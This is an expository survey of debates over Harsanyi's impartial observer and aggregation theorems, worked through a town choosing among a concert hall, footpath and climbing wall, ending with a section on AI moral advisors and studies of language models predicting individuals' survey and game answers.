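Suppose each resident's welfare is the natural logarithm of their number in the town's table. Ana's welfare with the hall is then ln 9, and Ben's is ln 2. Adding two logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so the hall's total is ln 18.

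| | Concert hall (x) | Footpath (y) | Climbing wall (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of vNM utilities | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| Total welfare | ln 18 ≈ 2.89 | ln 20 ≈ 3.00 | ln 27 ≈ 3.30 |

The wall comes first either way, but Harsanyi's formula ranks the hall second, although the footpath produces more welfare. In terms of welfare, his formula is e^(Ana's welfare) + e^(Ben's welfare). It therefore gives extra weight to gains for whoever is already better off, which no utilitarian would accept.

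(The example depends on where the table's zero is. If we first add 10 to every number, the products are 228 for the hall and 210 for the footpath, and total welfare favours the hall again.)

On this supposition, people also seek risk in their own welfare. A toss between the hall and the wall gives Ana an average welfare of 1.65. A better footpath with a vNM utility of 5.5 would give her 1.70 for certain. But she would choose the toss, because its vNM utility is 6. This choice is strange if she cares only about her own welfare, though not inconsistent.

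People are more often thought to be cautious about welfare, in which case the error is in the opposite direction. If welfare is the square of vNM utility, someone will take 50 units of welfare for certain over an even chance of 0 or 100, because the utility of the 50 is √50 ≈ 7.1 and the expected utility of the gamble is half of √100, or 5. Harsanyi's sum is then a sum of square roots of welfare, which favours the worse off.

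| If welfare is | Attitude to risk in welfare | Harsanyi's sum gives extra weight to | Ranking by total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| vNM utility itself | Neutral | Nobody | z, x, y |
| Its square | Cautious | The worse off | z, x, y |
| Its logarithm | Risk-seeking | The better off | z, y, x |

Dietrich (2025) develops this idea in *Welfare vs. Utility*. He treats vNM utility as a mixture of a person's welfare and their attitude to risk in welfare, and finds that Harsanyi's theorem supports the priority view once we separate the two. He proposes that society should instead add up welfare and adopt people's average attitude to risk when it evaluates gambles.

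### Roemer's two gamblers

In his chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), the economist John Roemer gives an example in which people have a reason to seek risk. Alicia is usually in low spirits, but facing a gamble cheers her up. Receiving x dollars for certain gives her a welfare of √x, while a gamble gives her the square root of its expected value in dollars. Since she cares only about her welfare, she ranks gambles by their expected value, so her vNM utility is the number of dollars. Bogdan is exactly like her, and they agree that a unit of welfare is worth the same to either of them.

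Harsanyi's observer must then rank ways of dividing money by a weighted sum of dollars. With equal weights, giving Alicia $100 and Bogdan nothing (a total of 100) ranks above giving them $36 each (72). But total welfare is 10 in the first case and 12 in the second, so a utilitarian would choose the second. Roemer points out that the observer can't fix this by choosing new weights for each set of options, because a formula that flexible would give no guidance about what to do. He concludes that Harsanyi confused a sum of vNM utilities with utilitarianism.

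The same thing happens when Alicia and Bogdan choose for themselves. Suppose one of them, chosen at random, will receive $100, and they can agree beforehand to split it equally. Splitting it would raise each person's average welfare across the two outcomes from 5 to 7.1. But both are indifferent between splitting the money and gambling, because facing the gamble already gives each of them a welfare of 7.1.

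This part of the example seems weak. If the excitement of gambling makes Alicia better off, winning $100 in a gamble is a different outcome from being given $100, and we should work out her vNM utilities for outcomes that include the excitement. Roemer could drop the excitement and say only that Alicia likes risk in welfare. But he would then rely entirely on his stipulation that x dollars give her a welfare of √x, and a defender of Harsanyi can ask what makes that true.

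### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The most direct reply to Sen is that people's vNM utility does measure their good. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, discusses what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, which holds that the best gamble for a person is the one with the highest expected good for that person. Adler and Decancq rely on the same idea when they assume that an observer is neutral about risks to welfare.

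If the hypothesis is true, and Ana prefers whichever gamble is better for her, then she ranks gambles by the average amount of good they give her. Numbers whose averages match her ranking of gambles are, by definition, her vNM utilities. These are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so her vNM utilities measure her good. Satoru Suzuki shows that the aggregation theorem then implies weighted utilitarianism, if people also agree about probabilities.

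But Sen can deny the hypothesis, since it rules out both caution and risk-seeking about one's own good. Broome defends the hypothesis by considering together the different contexts in which we weigh goods. Ana's utilities determine how a possible gain for her compares with a possible loss. By the aggregation theorem, the same utilities, once weighted, determine how her gains compare with Ben's losses. Broome extends this reasoning to gains and losses at different times. If we can use one scale for all these comparisons, it is natural to say it measures amounts of good.

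A believer in the priority view will disagree, and can say that the scale measures how much a benefit counts, which depends on both the size of the benefit and how badly off the person is. Broome needs a reason to think there is no separate fact about the size of the benefit. He doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another, but such a doubt is not an argument.

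Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse also replied to Weymark's claim that the choice of numbers is arbitrary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theory includes an operation that mixes options into gambles, as well as a preference relation. Mixing the hall and the wall with probability 1/2, for instance, produces the coin toss. On this view, numbers that average correctly are special because they reflect both how gambles are put together and how people rank them.

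Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, admits that he and Sen had overlooked this feature of the theory, but he still thinks it provides no compelling moral reason to use these numbers. A comparison with length suggests he may be right. When we lay two rods end to end, their lengths in metres add up. We could instead assign the rods numbers that multiply when we join them, and we would lose only convenience. Similarly, the logarithms of the utility numbers can reflect mixing if a gamble that gives a prize numbered w with probability p, and one numbered v otherwise, is assigned the number ln(p·e^w + (1 − p)·e^v). Even if mixing singled out one scale for gambles, Sen could still ask whether that scale measures welfare.

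Weymark considers a second proposal of Broome's and finds that it uses facts about how strongly people prefer things, in addition to the vNM axioms. Such facts would help if we could connect them to gambles. We might assume, for example, that Ana prefers a coin toss between the hall and the wall to a certain footpath exactly when her gain from footpath to hall is larger than her gain from wall to footpath. Fleurbaey and Mongin regard such an assumption as question-begging, because it is almost exactly what Harsanyi's critics deny.

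### Whether "twice the gain" has a settled meaning

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) argues that the dispute over the scale is about words. Someone storing cubic packages might ask whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer, because "twice as big" could refer to the edges, the faces or the volume. Everybody knows which of two packages is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle what "twice as big" means.

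Greaves thinks that talk about amounts of welfare was similarly imprecise before the 1940s. People agreed, for example, that $100 does more for someone when they are very poor than when they are comfortable, but several different scales fit such remarks. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to make the word more precise by picking the vNM scale, much as physicists after Einstein could decide to use "mass" for rest mass. On this reading he was still talking about welfare, and his theorems show that weighted utilitarianism is true if their assumptions are.

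Greaves uses this idea to explain why Harsanyi and Sen talked past each other. In 1976 Sen wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what the other's welfare numbers mean and is told that they reflect introspection. Harsanyi still couldn't see what such numbers were supposed to be. The next year he accused Sen of a "camouflage operation", in which we follow the utilitarian's formula but refuse to call the quantities in it welfare. Greaves rejects the principle behind each position. She argues that we can't demand a separate measuring procedure for every term, since Newton's "force" and "mass" would fail that test, but also that feeling sure a question has an answer doesn't show that it has one.

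Someone who disagrees with Greaves should be able to say what the rival scale is. She knows of three suggestions that don't start from vNM utility:

- A hedonist could count how many levels of happiness lie between two states.
- A hedonist could use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons.
- If welfare consists of independent parts, such as health, housing and education, we could use the scale on which the values of the parts add up.

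Each suggestion relies on doubtful assumptions. For instance, there may be no smallest steps in happiness, and the value of a large house may depend on one's health. Greaves also thinks the vNM scale has an advantage over the first two because it comes from judgements about which gambles are better, and so reflects how much a change matters. Levels of happiness, by contrast, might be close together in one part of the range and far apart in another for reasons unrelated to their importance.

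Greaves's reply is strongest against someone who, like Roemer, stipulates a scale. It is weaker against a hedonist who believes that happiness comes in amounts. She accepts that Sen and Weymark would be right if "well-being" already referred to some other definite scale, such as the count of levels. A preference-satisfaction theorist might have a rival scale too. Greaves and Lederman considered the idea that it is a basic fact that some desires are stronger than others, and these strengths might not match vNM utilities.

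Defining amounts of welfare by vNM utility also leaves open whether a person's attitude to risk should affect what the town builds. Suppose Ana becomes more cautious about gambles, so that her vNM utility for the footpath rises from 4 to 8 while everything else in the table stays the same. The footpath's total rises from 9 to 13, which is now higher than the wall's. It seems odd that the town should build the footpath because one resident has become more cautious. Greaves can answer that the scale should come from which gambles are better for Ana, and these may not be the ones she prefers. Harsanyi can't easily give this answer, because he made people's own preferences the basic test of what is good for them.

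### Starting from a utilitarian ranking

Fleurbaey and Mongin respond to Sen by adding the independent concept of welfare that he found missing. They imagine a classical utilitarian who has never thought about risk and who ranks outcomes by the sum of people's welfare. Each person's welfare numbers must rank outcomes in the same order as that person's preferences, but they are otherwise unrestricted, so they could be the logarithms or the squares of vNM utilities.

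The crucial assumption is that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The extended ranking must satisfy the vNM axioms and treat two gambles as equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that the welfare numbers must then be vNM utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The aggregation theorem implies that the extended ranking orders outcomes by a weighted sum of vNM utilities. When there is no risk, the ranking also orders them by the sum of welfare, so the two sums must put all outcomes in the same order. If the outcomes vary widely enough and continuously, this is possible only if each person's welfare is a straight-line function of their vNM utility.

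The logarithm shows how the requirement can fail. Suppose three outcomes give Ana and Ben vNM utilities of (1, 16), (2, 8) and (4, 4). Each has a total welfare of ln 16, so the classical utilitarian is indifferent between them. A weighted sum of vNM utilities makes the first two equal only if Ana's weight is eight times Ben's, and the last two equal only if it is twice Ben's. No pair of weights does both. (The town's three projects wouldn't reveal the problem, because counting Ben's utilities double gives them the same order as the logarithms do.)

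The conflict also appears when this utilitarian judges a gamble. Suppose the town improves the footpath so that it gives each resident a vNM utility of 5. Its total welfare is then ln 25 ≈ 3.22. The coin toss between the hall and the wall has an expected total of 3.09, so someone who maximises expected total welfare must choose the footpath. But Ana and Ben would both rather have the toss, which gives her an expected vNM utility of 6 and him 5.5.

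The utilitarian could avoid overruling them by adding the logarithms of the two utilities for the toss itself. This gives ln 33, which is more than the footpath's ln 25. But it is also more than the wall's ln 27 and the hall's ln 18, so the toss would be better than either of its possible results, which the vNM axioms don't allow.

*A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* describes a more general conflict of this kind, finding that no way of evaluating policies can be rational, respect people's preferences, and keep their attitudes to risk out of decisions that involve no risk. This is awkward for anyone who takes Sen's point to mean that the town should ignore the residents' attitudes to gambling when it chooses between a hall and a footpath.

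Fleurbaey and Mongin show that the utilitarian's welfare numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. It follows that any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank policies by a weighted sum of those same numbers. The weights may be unequal, which they admit is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

The theorem is a good answer to a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions but denies that vNM utility measures welfare, because it proves that these views are inconsistent. It is less effective against people who aren't utilitarians. Someone who holds the priority view could say that welfare is the square of vNM utility, accept Harsanyi's conditions, and conclude that the classical utilitarian's ranking is wrong.

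Greaves objects that the added welfare numbers are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics", since there was never a definite quantity for them to stand for. This seems too harsh. The theorem applies to any scale that meets its technical requirements, so we don't have to know which one people originally meant. Under the theorem, adding up welfare on that scale is compatible with Harsanyi's conditions only if the scale agrees with vNM utility. This even gives a utilitarian a reason to make the choice Greaves recommends.

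Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proves a similar result. He starts with people who can say which of two improvements is larger, and with a theorem by Charles Harvey under which society adds up utilities that measure the size of improvements. If Harvey's and Harsanyi's theorems both apply to a society, these utilities must coincide with vNM utilities. Hosoya finds it paradoxical that two such different ideas of utility should be the same, and concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. Sen's supporters could say the same about Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption that the utilitarian ranking extends to gambles.

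### Utilities with a common unit

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) offer a new answer to Weymark's charge that the choice of numbers is arbitrary. They ask when a set of utility functions could share a unit. They define a unit as a way of adding an amount t of something to any situation, described without mentioning anybody's preferences. Someone's utility is in that unit if adding t always raises it by t. People's utilities are comparable if they are all in the same unit. Money would be such a unit if every extra dollar raised everyone's utility by 1.

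This requirement rules out almost nothing for one person, because every sufficiently smooth utility function has some unit. It becomes restrictive when people must share the same unit. For example, two people with identical preferences can't have comparable utilities if one person's numbers are the logarithms of the other's.

Caradonna and Raines apply the idea to gambles over money prizes, where everyone agrees which prize is worst. There are two basic kinds of common unit:

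- We can move a fixed amount of probability from some prizes to others that everybody likes better. This adds a constant to each person's vNM utility, so the comparable numbers are vNM utilities, rescaled so that the move is worth the same to everyone.
- We can multiply the probability of every prize except the worst by the same factor. If the worst prize has a utility of 0, this multiplies each person's vNM utility by that factor, and so adds a constant to its logarithm. The comparable numbers are then the logarithms.

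If the society is large and varied enough, the only other possibilities are mixtures of these two. Squares and square roots don't have a common unit. Caradonna and Raines also show that a planner who meets conditions like Arrow's and uses only the comparisons that a common unit allows must add up the comparable utilities. So Weymark was right that other numbers can describe each person's preferences equally well, but few of them can describe everybody's preferences in a common unit.

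This result makes the logarithm example harder to dismiss. Suppose that both residents like having no project least, and that it scores 0 for each of them on the table's scale. The second kind of unit then gives the logarithms used earlier, and ranks the footpath above the hall. Economists call this rule the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. An advantage is that David and Elena would agree on the ranking, since doubling all of Ben's numbers doubles every product. But the ranking depends heavily on which option is treated as the worst, as the effect of adding 10 to the table showed.

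Even someone who prefers the first kind of unit has to choose which probabilities to move. Suppose the unit consists of moving probability from the footpath to a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the hall and a 1/2 chance of the wall. On the table's numbers, moving all the probability is worth 2 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. Treating these gains as equal means dividing her row by 2 and his by 0.5, which gives the wall the highest sum, 19.5. If the gamble instead has a 1/4 chance of the hall and a 3/4 chance of the wall, the move is worth 0.5 to Ana and 2.25 to Ben. Dividing by these gains gives the hall the highest sum, 18.9, compared with about 10 for each of the others.

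Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units requires further economic or moral considerations. They also say that comparable utilities needn't reflect the satisfaction people actually feel. In a large and varied society, everyone's welfare might be the square root of their vNM utility, as Roemer supposed for Alicia and Bogdan. A planner couldn't find a common unit of this kind for those welfare numbers, but a utilitarian would still want to add them.

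## Changing the axioms to allow for fairness and different attitudes to risk

Even someone who accepts that vNM utilities measure welfare may dislike how Harsanyi's average treats chance. Suppose the town has one garden plot to give away and can't divide it. Ana and Ben would each be at level 9 with the plot and level 1 without it. The town could give it to Ana or toss a coin. An observer with an equal chance of being either resident has a 1/2 chance of getting the plot in both cases, so both policies are worth 5.

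The economist Peter Diamond raised a case of this kind against Harsanyi in 1967. He thought a fair-minded person might prefer the toss because it gives each resident a "fair shake". Diamond was discussing the aggregation theorem, but his objection also applies to the impartial observer theorem, because both require the moral ranking to satisfy the independence axiom. Under that axiom, if giving the plot to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, a toss between them is exactly as good as giving it to either one outright.

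*Fairness and risk attitudes* presents Diamond's case as a table like this one:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Ana gets the plot | Ben gets the plot |
| Gift to Ana | Ana gets the plot | Ana gets the plot |

The policies have the same result if the coin lands heads, and different but equally good results if it lands tails. Anyone who still prefers the toss must think that something matters besides who ends up with the plot.

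One response is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss may be better for Ben than never having had a chance, and a utilitarian who counts this difference can prefer the toss. Broome deals with fairness this way, by making the method of allocation part of the outcome. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that we have to describe outcomes carefully, but adds that this doesn't settle how to describe them or whether we can do so without contradiction. The approach is easy to apply if Ben resents being passed over, but harder if he never learns that there was a plot.

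### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make decisions fairer. In a 1975 passage that Hosoya quotes, he argued that people who act for society must follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their own affairs. On this view, if Ana should satisfy the independence axiom, the town certainly should. Sen replied that he didn't think a higher standard of rationality meant satisfying the independence axiom. Hosoya adds that one of Harsanyi's assumptions prevents society from being more averse to risk than its members, which doesn't seem to be a higher standard.

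Harsanyi also argued that the town's coin would be unnecessary even if lotteries were fair. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote him asking why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Everyone already had the same chance, before birth so to speak, of becoming the person who gets the plot. He gave the example of a government that uses genetic engineering to reshuffle people's genes at random. Few of us would think this fairer than accepting the genes nature gave us.

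A related worry is that the town could never stop tossing. If a toss is better than giving Ana the plot, it seems the town should toss again after she wins.

Epstein and Segal answer that the town should judge the whole procedure from the start. If it tossed again whenever Ana won, she would have only a 1/4 chance of the plot and Ben would have 3/4. Once she has won a fair toss, Ben no longer has an equal claim. They say the same about genes. If nature has already given everyone an equal chance, a second lottery gains nothing and may make things worse. They think utilitarians have the stranger view. Suppose transplants were free and safe, and the government could make a randomly chosen healthy person swap organs with someone whose organ had failed. A utilitarian would be indifferent between the swap and leaving both people as they were.

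This seems a good answer to the worry about endless tossing. It is a less complete answer to Harsanyi's point about nature, because Epstein and Segal's theory calls for a lottery only if society regards the competing claims as equal, and it leaves open how far back society should look to decide this. But a real lottery can also stop an official from giving the plot to a friend, which an imagined lottery before birth can't do. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a sailor who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against partiality.

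### Real chances and imagined ones

In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010) trace the dispute to Harsanyi treating identity lotteries and outcome lotteries as interchangeable. They call identity lotteries "accidents of birth" and outcome lotteries "life chances", and let the observer care about the difference.

Their observer ranks pairs (z, ℓ), where z gives the chance of being each person and ℓ is the outcome lottery that a policy creates. Grant and colleagues make three main assumptions:

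- Acceptance holds for outcome lotteries as well as for certain results.
- Each person's preferences satisfy independence for outcome lotteries.
- The observer's preferences satisfy independence for identity lotteries.

Independence therefore applies to each person only for the gambles that person faces. The observer must then rank pairs by

V(z, ℓ) = z₁ × φ₁(U₁(ℓ)) + … + zₙ × φₙ(Uₙ(ℓ))

where zᵢ is the chance of being person i, Uᵢ(ℓ) is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is some increasing function. The proof has three main steps:

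1. By independence for identity lotteries, the value of a pair is an average of the values of being each person and facing ℓ, weighted by the chances in z.
2. By acceptance, the value of being Ana and facing ℓ ranks outcome lotteries exactly as Ana does.
3. Ana's expected utility ranks them in this way too. Two sets of numbers that give the same ranking can differ only by an increasing function, which is φ.

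(The theorem also assumes that no outcome lottery is better for somebody without being worse for somebody else. The town's projects violate this, since both residents prefer a toss between the hall and the wall to the footpath. The formula still holds without the condition, but the observer's preferences no longer fix its numbers so tightly.)

Harsanyi's average is the special case where every φ is a straight line. Suppose instead that φ is the square root function for both residents and the observer has an equal chance of being either.

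| | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Plain average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot to Ana | 9 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Coin toss for the plot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Concert hall | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.21 |
| Climbing wall | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2.37 |
| Coin toss between hall and wall | 6 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 2.40 |

The square root is concave, meaning its graph gets flatter as the numbers rise. Raising Ben's expected utility from 1 to 5 therefore adds more than lowering Ana's from 9 to 5 takes away, so the toss for the plot is better than the gift. The observer averages over the two sides of the coin before taking the square root. Taking the roots of 9 and 1 first would instead give 2 for both policies.

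The change also affects the town's main decision. Harsanyi's observer would build the wall, but this observer would rather toss a coin between the wall and the hall. It would prefer even more a lottery that gave the wall about a 68% chance.

An observer of this kind wants people to have equal prospects, but not necessarily equal outcomes. If the town tosses a coin to hand out tickets, the observer doesn't mind whether the toss decides if Ana and Ben both win or both lose, or decides which one of them wins, because each has a 1/2 chance either way. The footpath, which leaves the residents nearly equal, scores only 2.12. So the theorem can accommodate Diamond's objection, but not every egalitarian objection.

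### The indifference that brings back the average

Grant and colleagues also identify exactly what an observer must believe to reach Harsanyi's formula. An observer can have a 1/2 chance of the plot in two ways. With a real toss, the observer is certain to be Ana, and a coin toss determines who gets the plot. With an imagined toss, the plot goes to Ana, and a coin toss determines whether the observer is Ana or Ben. The real toss is worth φ(5), and the imagined one is worth half of φ(9) plus half of φ(1).

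An observer is indifferent between them only if φ(5) lies halfway between φ(1) and φ(9). If the observer is indifferent in all such comparisons, whatever the probabilities, φ must be a straight line. Its values are then vNM utilities, and an equal chance of being anyone gives Harsanyi's plain average. In this case, Grant and colleagues no longer need to assume that people's own preferences satisfy independence, because it follows from the other assumptions. An observer who always likes the real toss at least as much as the alternative has a concave φ.

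Harsanyi never stated the indifference separately. It follows from his version of independence, which also covers comparisons between a mixture of identities and a mixture of outcomes.

A good reason to reject it is that a real toss gives Ben a chance of the plot, while an imagined one gives nobody anything. But this reason comes from concern for Ben. Someone who wanted only the best prospects for themselves would have no reason to prefer the real toss, because their chance of the plot is the same either way. Harsanyi hoped to get moral conclusions from a self-interested choice made in ignorance, but an observer who prefers the real toss because it is fair already has a moral view.

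### Who faces the risk

The functions can also differ between people, which lets the observer take account of their attitudes to risk. Suppose the town can divide the plot, and the observer thinks any given share is equally good for either resident. Ana is indifferent between half the plot and a coin toss for all of it. Ben is more cautious, and is indifferent between a third of the plot and the same coin toss.

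By acceptance, facing the toss as Ana is as good as having half the plot, and facing it as Ben is as good as having a third, so the observer should prefer to face it as Ana. Harsanyi's formula doesn't allow this, because if both residents get the same utility from having the whole plot, and the same utility from having none of it, they must also get the same utility from the toss. Pattanaik had noticed the underlying problem in 1968, when he wrote that reducing the two kinds of lottery to one will "combine attitudes to risk of more than one person".

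Using different functions for Ana and Ben solves this problem but can reverse the observer's preference for fairness. Suppose the observer scores each share by its size. A toss for the whole plot is worth 1/2 to the observer as Ana and 1/3 as Ben, or about 0.42 on average. Giving the whole plot to Ana is worth 1 as Ana and 0 as Ben, or 0.5 on average, so the observer would rather not toss. Grant and colleagues describe an extreme case where everybody hates real gambles but the observer hardly minds imagined ones. This observer might prefer a society in which people's fates are mostly settled by the time they are born.

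One could require the observer not to care which of two people faces equivalent risks. All the functions must then be the same, but they can still be concave. By contrast, an observer who is indifferent between real and imagined chances must also ignore differences in people's attitudes to risk.

Another problem raised by the theorem is that informed observers may disagree. Even if they all know how well off each person would be under every gamble, they may feel differently about the identity lottery and so use different functions. Ruling this out requires assuming that the observer's utilities, each person's welfare and each person's vNM utilities are all the same numbers. Grant and colleagues think that making this assumption goes well beyond deriving utilitarianism from rationality alone.

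### Personal probabilities

Mongin keeps expected utility but drops the assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being each person. His observer has two rankings. The first is of extended lotteries, which specify the observer's chance of being each person. The second, the observer's moral ranking, is of social states, which give each person a result or a gamble but don't specify the observer's chance of being anyone. Both rankings satisfy the vNM axioms. When the observer considers only what happens to Ana, both must agree with Ana's preferences.

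Together, the rankings show the probability of being each person that the observer acts on. Suppose David's ranking of extended lotteries gives the town's original table, but he is indifferent between the hall and the wall as social states. On that table, the hall and the wall tie only if the probability of being Ana is 7/13, so he must be acting on that probability. Another observer with the same table might be indifferent between the hall and the footpath. If p is that observer's probability of being Ana, then 5p = 3(1 − p), so p is 3/8.

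Each observer therefore has a formula of the form

W(x) = p₁ × u(x, 1) + … + pₙ × u(x, n)

in which both the probabilities and the utilities can differ from one observer to another.

The theorem's advantage is that the observer's preferences fix the weights uniquely. In the earlier theorems, we could double Ben's utilities and halve his weight without changing the ranking of policies. Here, doubling his utilities would misdescribe how David ranks gambles with stated probabilities. Mongin borrowed this technique from Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who derived personal probabilities by comparing gambles with stated probabilities to prospects without them.

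But the weights are personal and usually unequal, and Mongin accepts that the result falls short of utilitarianism. The result also doesn't help with Diamond's case, because an observer who gives Ana a probability of 7/13 values handing her the plot at 5.3 and tossing for it at only 5.

The weights are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Nobody is really uncertain whether they are Ana or Ben, so we can't check p against any evidence. An observer who cares more about Ana would produce the same rankings as one who thinks they are more likely to be her. We can therefore use the theorem to find how much each person counts for an observer, but not whether that observer is impartial.

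### Other changes to the axioms

Some theorems reach a similar formula from weaker assumptions. In *An informationally parsimonious impartial observer theorem*, Karni and Weymark (1998) prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem in which the observer has to rank only extended lotteries that give an equal chance of being anyone. The observer never has to say whether being Ana for certain is better than being Ben for certain. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas drop two of the vNM axioms from the aggregation theorem. They still get expected total utility, but each utility may be a list of numbers rather than a single one. This allows for goods that outrank any amount of another good, and for options that nobody can compare.

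Epstein and Segal change the aggregation theorem more radically, by replacing independence for society with two other conditions. Suppose society is indifferent between two policies. A lottery that gives them chances of 1/3 and 2/3 must then be as good as one that gives them 2/3 and 1/3. If some people prefer one policy and some prefer the other, an even lottery must be better than either policy. Together with the Pareto principle and continuity, these conditions imply that society ranks policies by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple version for two people is

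W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where λ is at least 0 and at most 1. If λ is 1/2, giving Ana the plot scores 59 and tossing for it scores 75. If λ is 1, both score 100 and the rule is utilitarian, a limit that their conditions exclude. The numbers need a meaningful zero as well as a common unit, so this version relies on more information about welfare than Harsanyi's does.

The observer in Gajdos and Kandil's *The ignorant observer* has no definite probability of being any particular person, and ranks policies by a mix of the lowest and the average expected utility. If the lowest has weight θ and the average has weight 1 − θ, giving Ana the plot is worth 5 − 4θ and tossing for it is worth 5, so the toss ranks higher whenever θ is positive. A self-interested observer may therefore have a reason to agree with Diamond, because someone who doesn't know how likely they are to be Ben may want to make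 sure that Ben has a chance.

All these theorems assume that people agree about the chances of real events. *The Impartial Observer under Uncertainty* (Berens and Chochua, 2017) extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who have their own beliefs about events with no given probabilities. As with the duel, differing beliefs make it harder for society to respect the preferences everyone shares.

Two papers from 2026 change what the ranking is about. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* allows people to care about what happens to others, a concern Harsanyi would have left out of social utility. If two lotteries differ only in Ana's own prospects, society must follow her preference between them. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* compares the range of incomes open to different demographic groups. Each group has the same weight, and exchanging two groups' income distributions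 makes society neither better nor worse off. This resembles Diamond's concern because it judges a society by people's prospects as well as by who ends up with what.

The table compares the main theorems. Its last column assumes that the plot is equally good for Ana and Ben.

| Theorem | Change to Harsanyi's assumptions | Resulting rule | Is a toss better than giving Ana the plot? |
|---|---|---|---|
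| Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem | None | Average utility | No, they are equally good |
| Karni and Weymark | The observer ranks only equal-chance extended lotteries | Average utility | No, they are equally good |
| Grant and colleagues, general case | Independence applies only to the gambles each person faces | Average of transformed expected utilities | It depends on the functions |
| The same, with a strict preference for real chances | The observer prefers real chances to imagined ones | The same, with concave functions | Yes |
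| The same, with indifference between real and imagined chances | The observer treats the two kinds of lottery alike | Average utility | No, they are equally good |
| Mongin | Personal probabilities replace equal chances | Weighted average, different for each observer | Only if Ben has the larger weight |
| *The ignorant observer* | The observer has no definite probabilities | Mix of the lowest and the average expected utility | Yes, if the lowest has any weight |
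| Epstein and Segal | Symmetry and a preference for lotteries replace independence for society | Quadratic function of expected utilities | Yes |
| McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas | Neither continuity nor completeness | Expected total utility, with lists of numbers as utilities | No, they are equally good |

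## Using an AI system as the observer

The town's observer has to understand two very different residents, set aside personal tastes and treat both residents alike. An AI system may seem well suited to this because it can take in far more information about Ana and Ben than a neighbour could, and it would not use a concert hall or a climbing wall itself.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a program modelled partly on Firth's ideal observer. It would gather facts and tell a user which option best fits the user's principles, for instance which restaurants avoid factory-farmed meat. Like Firth's observer, it would be dispassionate and consistent, and it would favour nobody unless the user told it to. But its moral criteria would come from the user, within limits that a panel of experts might set, such as never advising anyone to steal. Ana's program and Ben's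 could therefore give opposite advice about the same project even if both worked as intended. A user who wanted to help whoever is worse off would also have to tell the program what makes one person worse off than another, which is the question the town wanted the program to answer.

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) suggest building human moral judgement into AI while guarding against ignorance, confusion and bias. Their test case is allocating kidneys for transplant. Such a system could learn how people weigh one patient's needs against another's, but if those people disagree as David and Elena do, it will learn their disagreement too.

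### Predicting one person's answers

Predicting what each resident would choose or report is the easiest part of the observer's job to test. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text. Researchers have given them information about a real person and asked them to answer questions as that person would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, for example deciding how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. The latest version of the study used the model Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers the researchers had withheld from it.

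| Information given to the model | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

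Always guessing the most common survey answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. Interviews were more useful than surveys for questions about religion, class and well-being.

The extra information didn't help with the games, where guessing the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. This matters for the town because vNM utilities come from choices. None of the games was a simple gamble between outcomes, but the results give little reason to think a model could work out Ana's 1/6 from an interview, without offering her gambles.

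Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their simulated "twins". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.20. Most of the work used GPT-4.1, but newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

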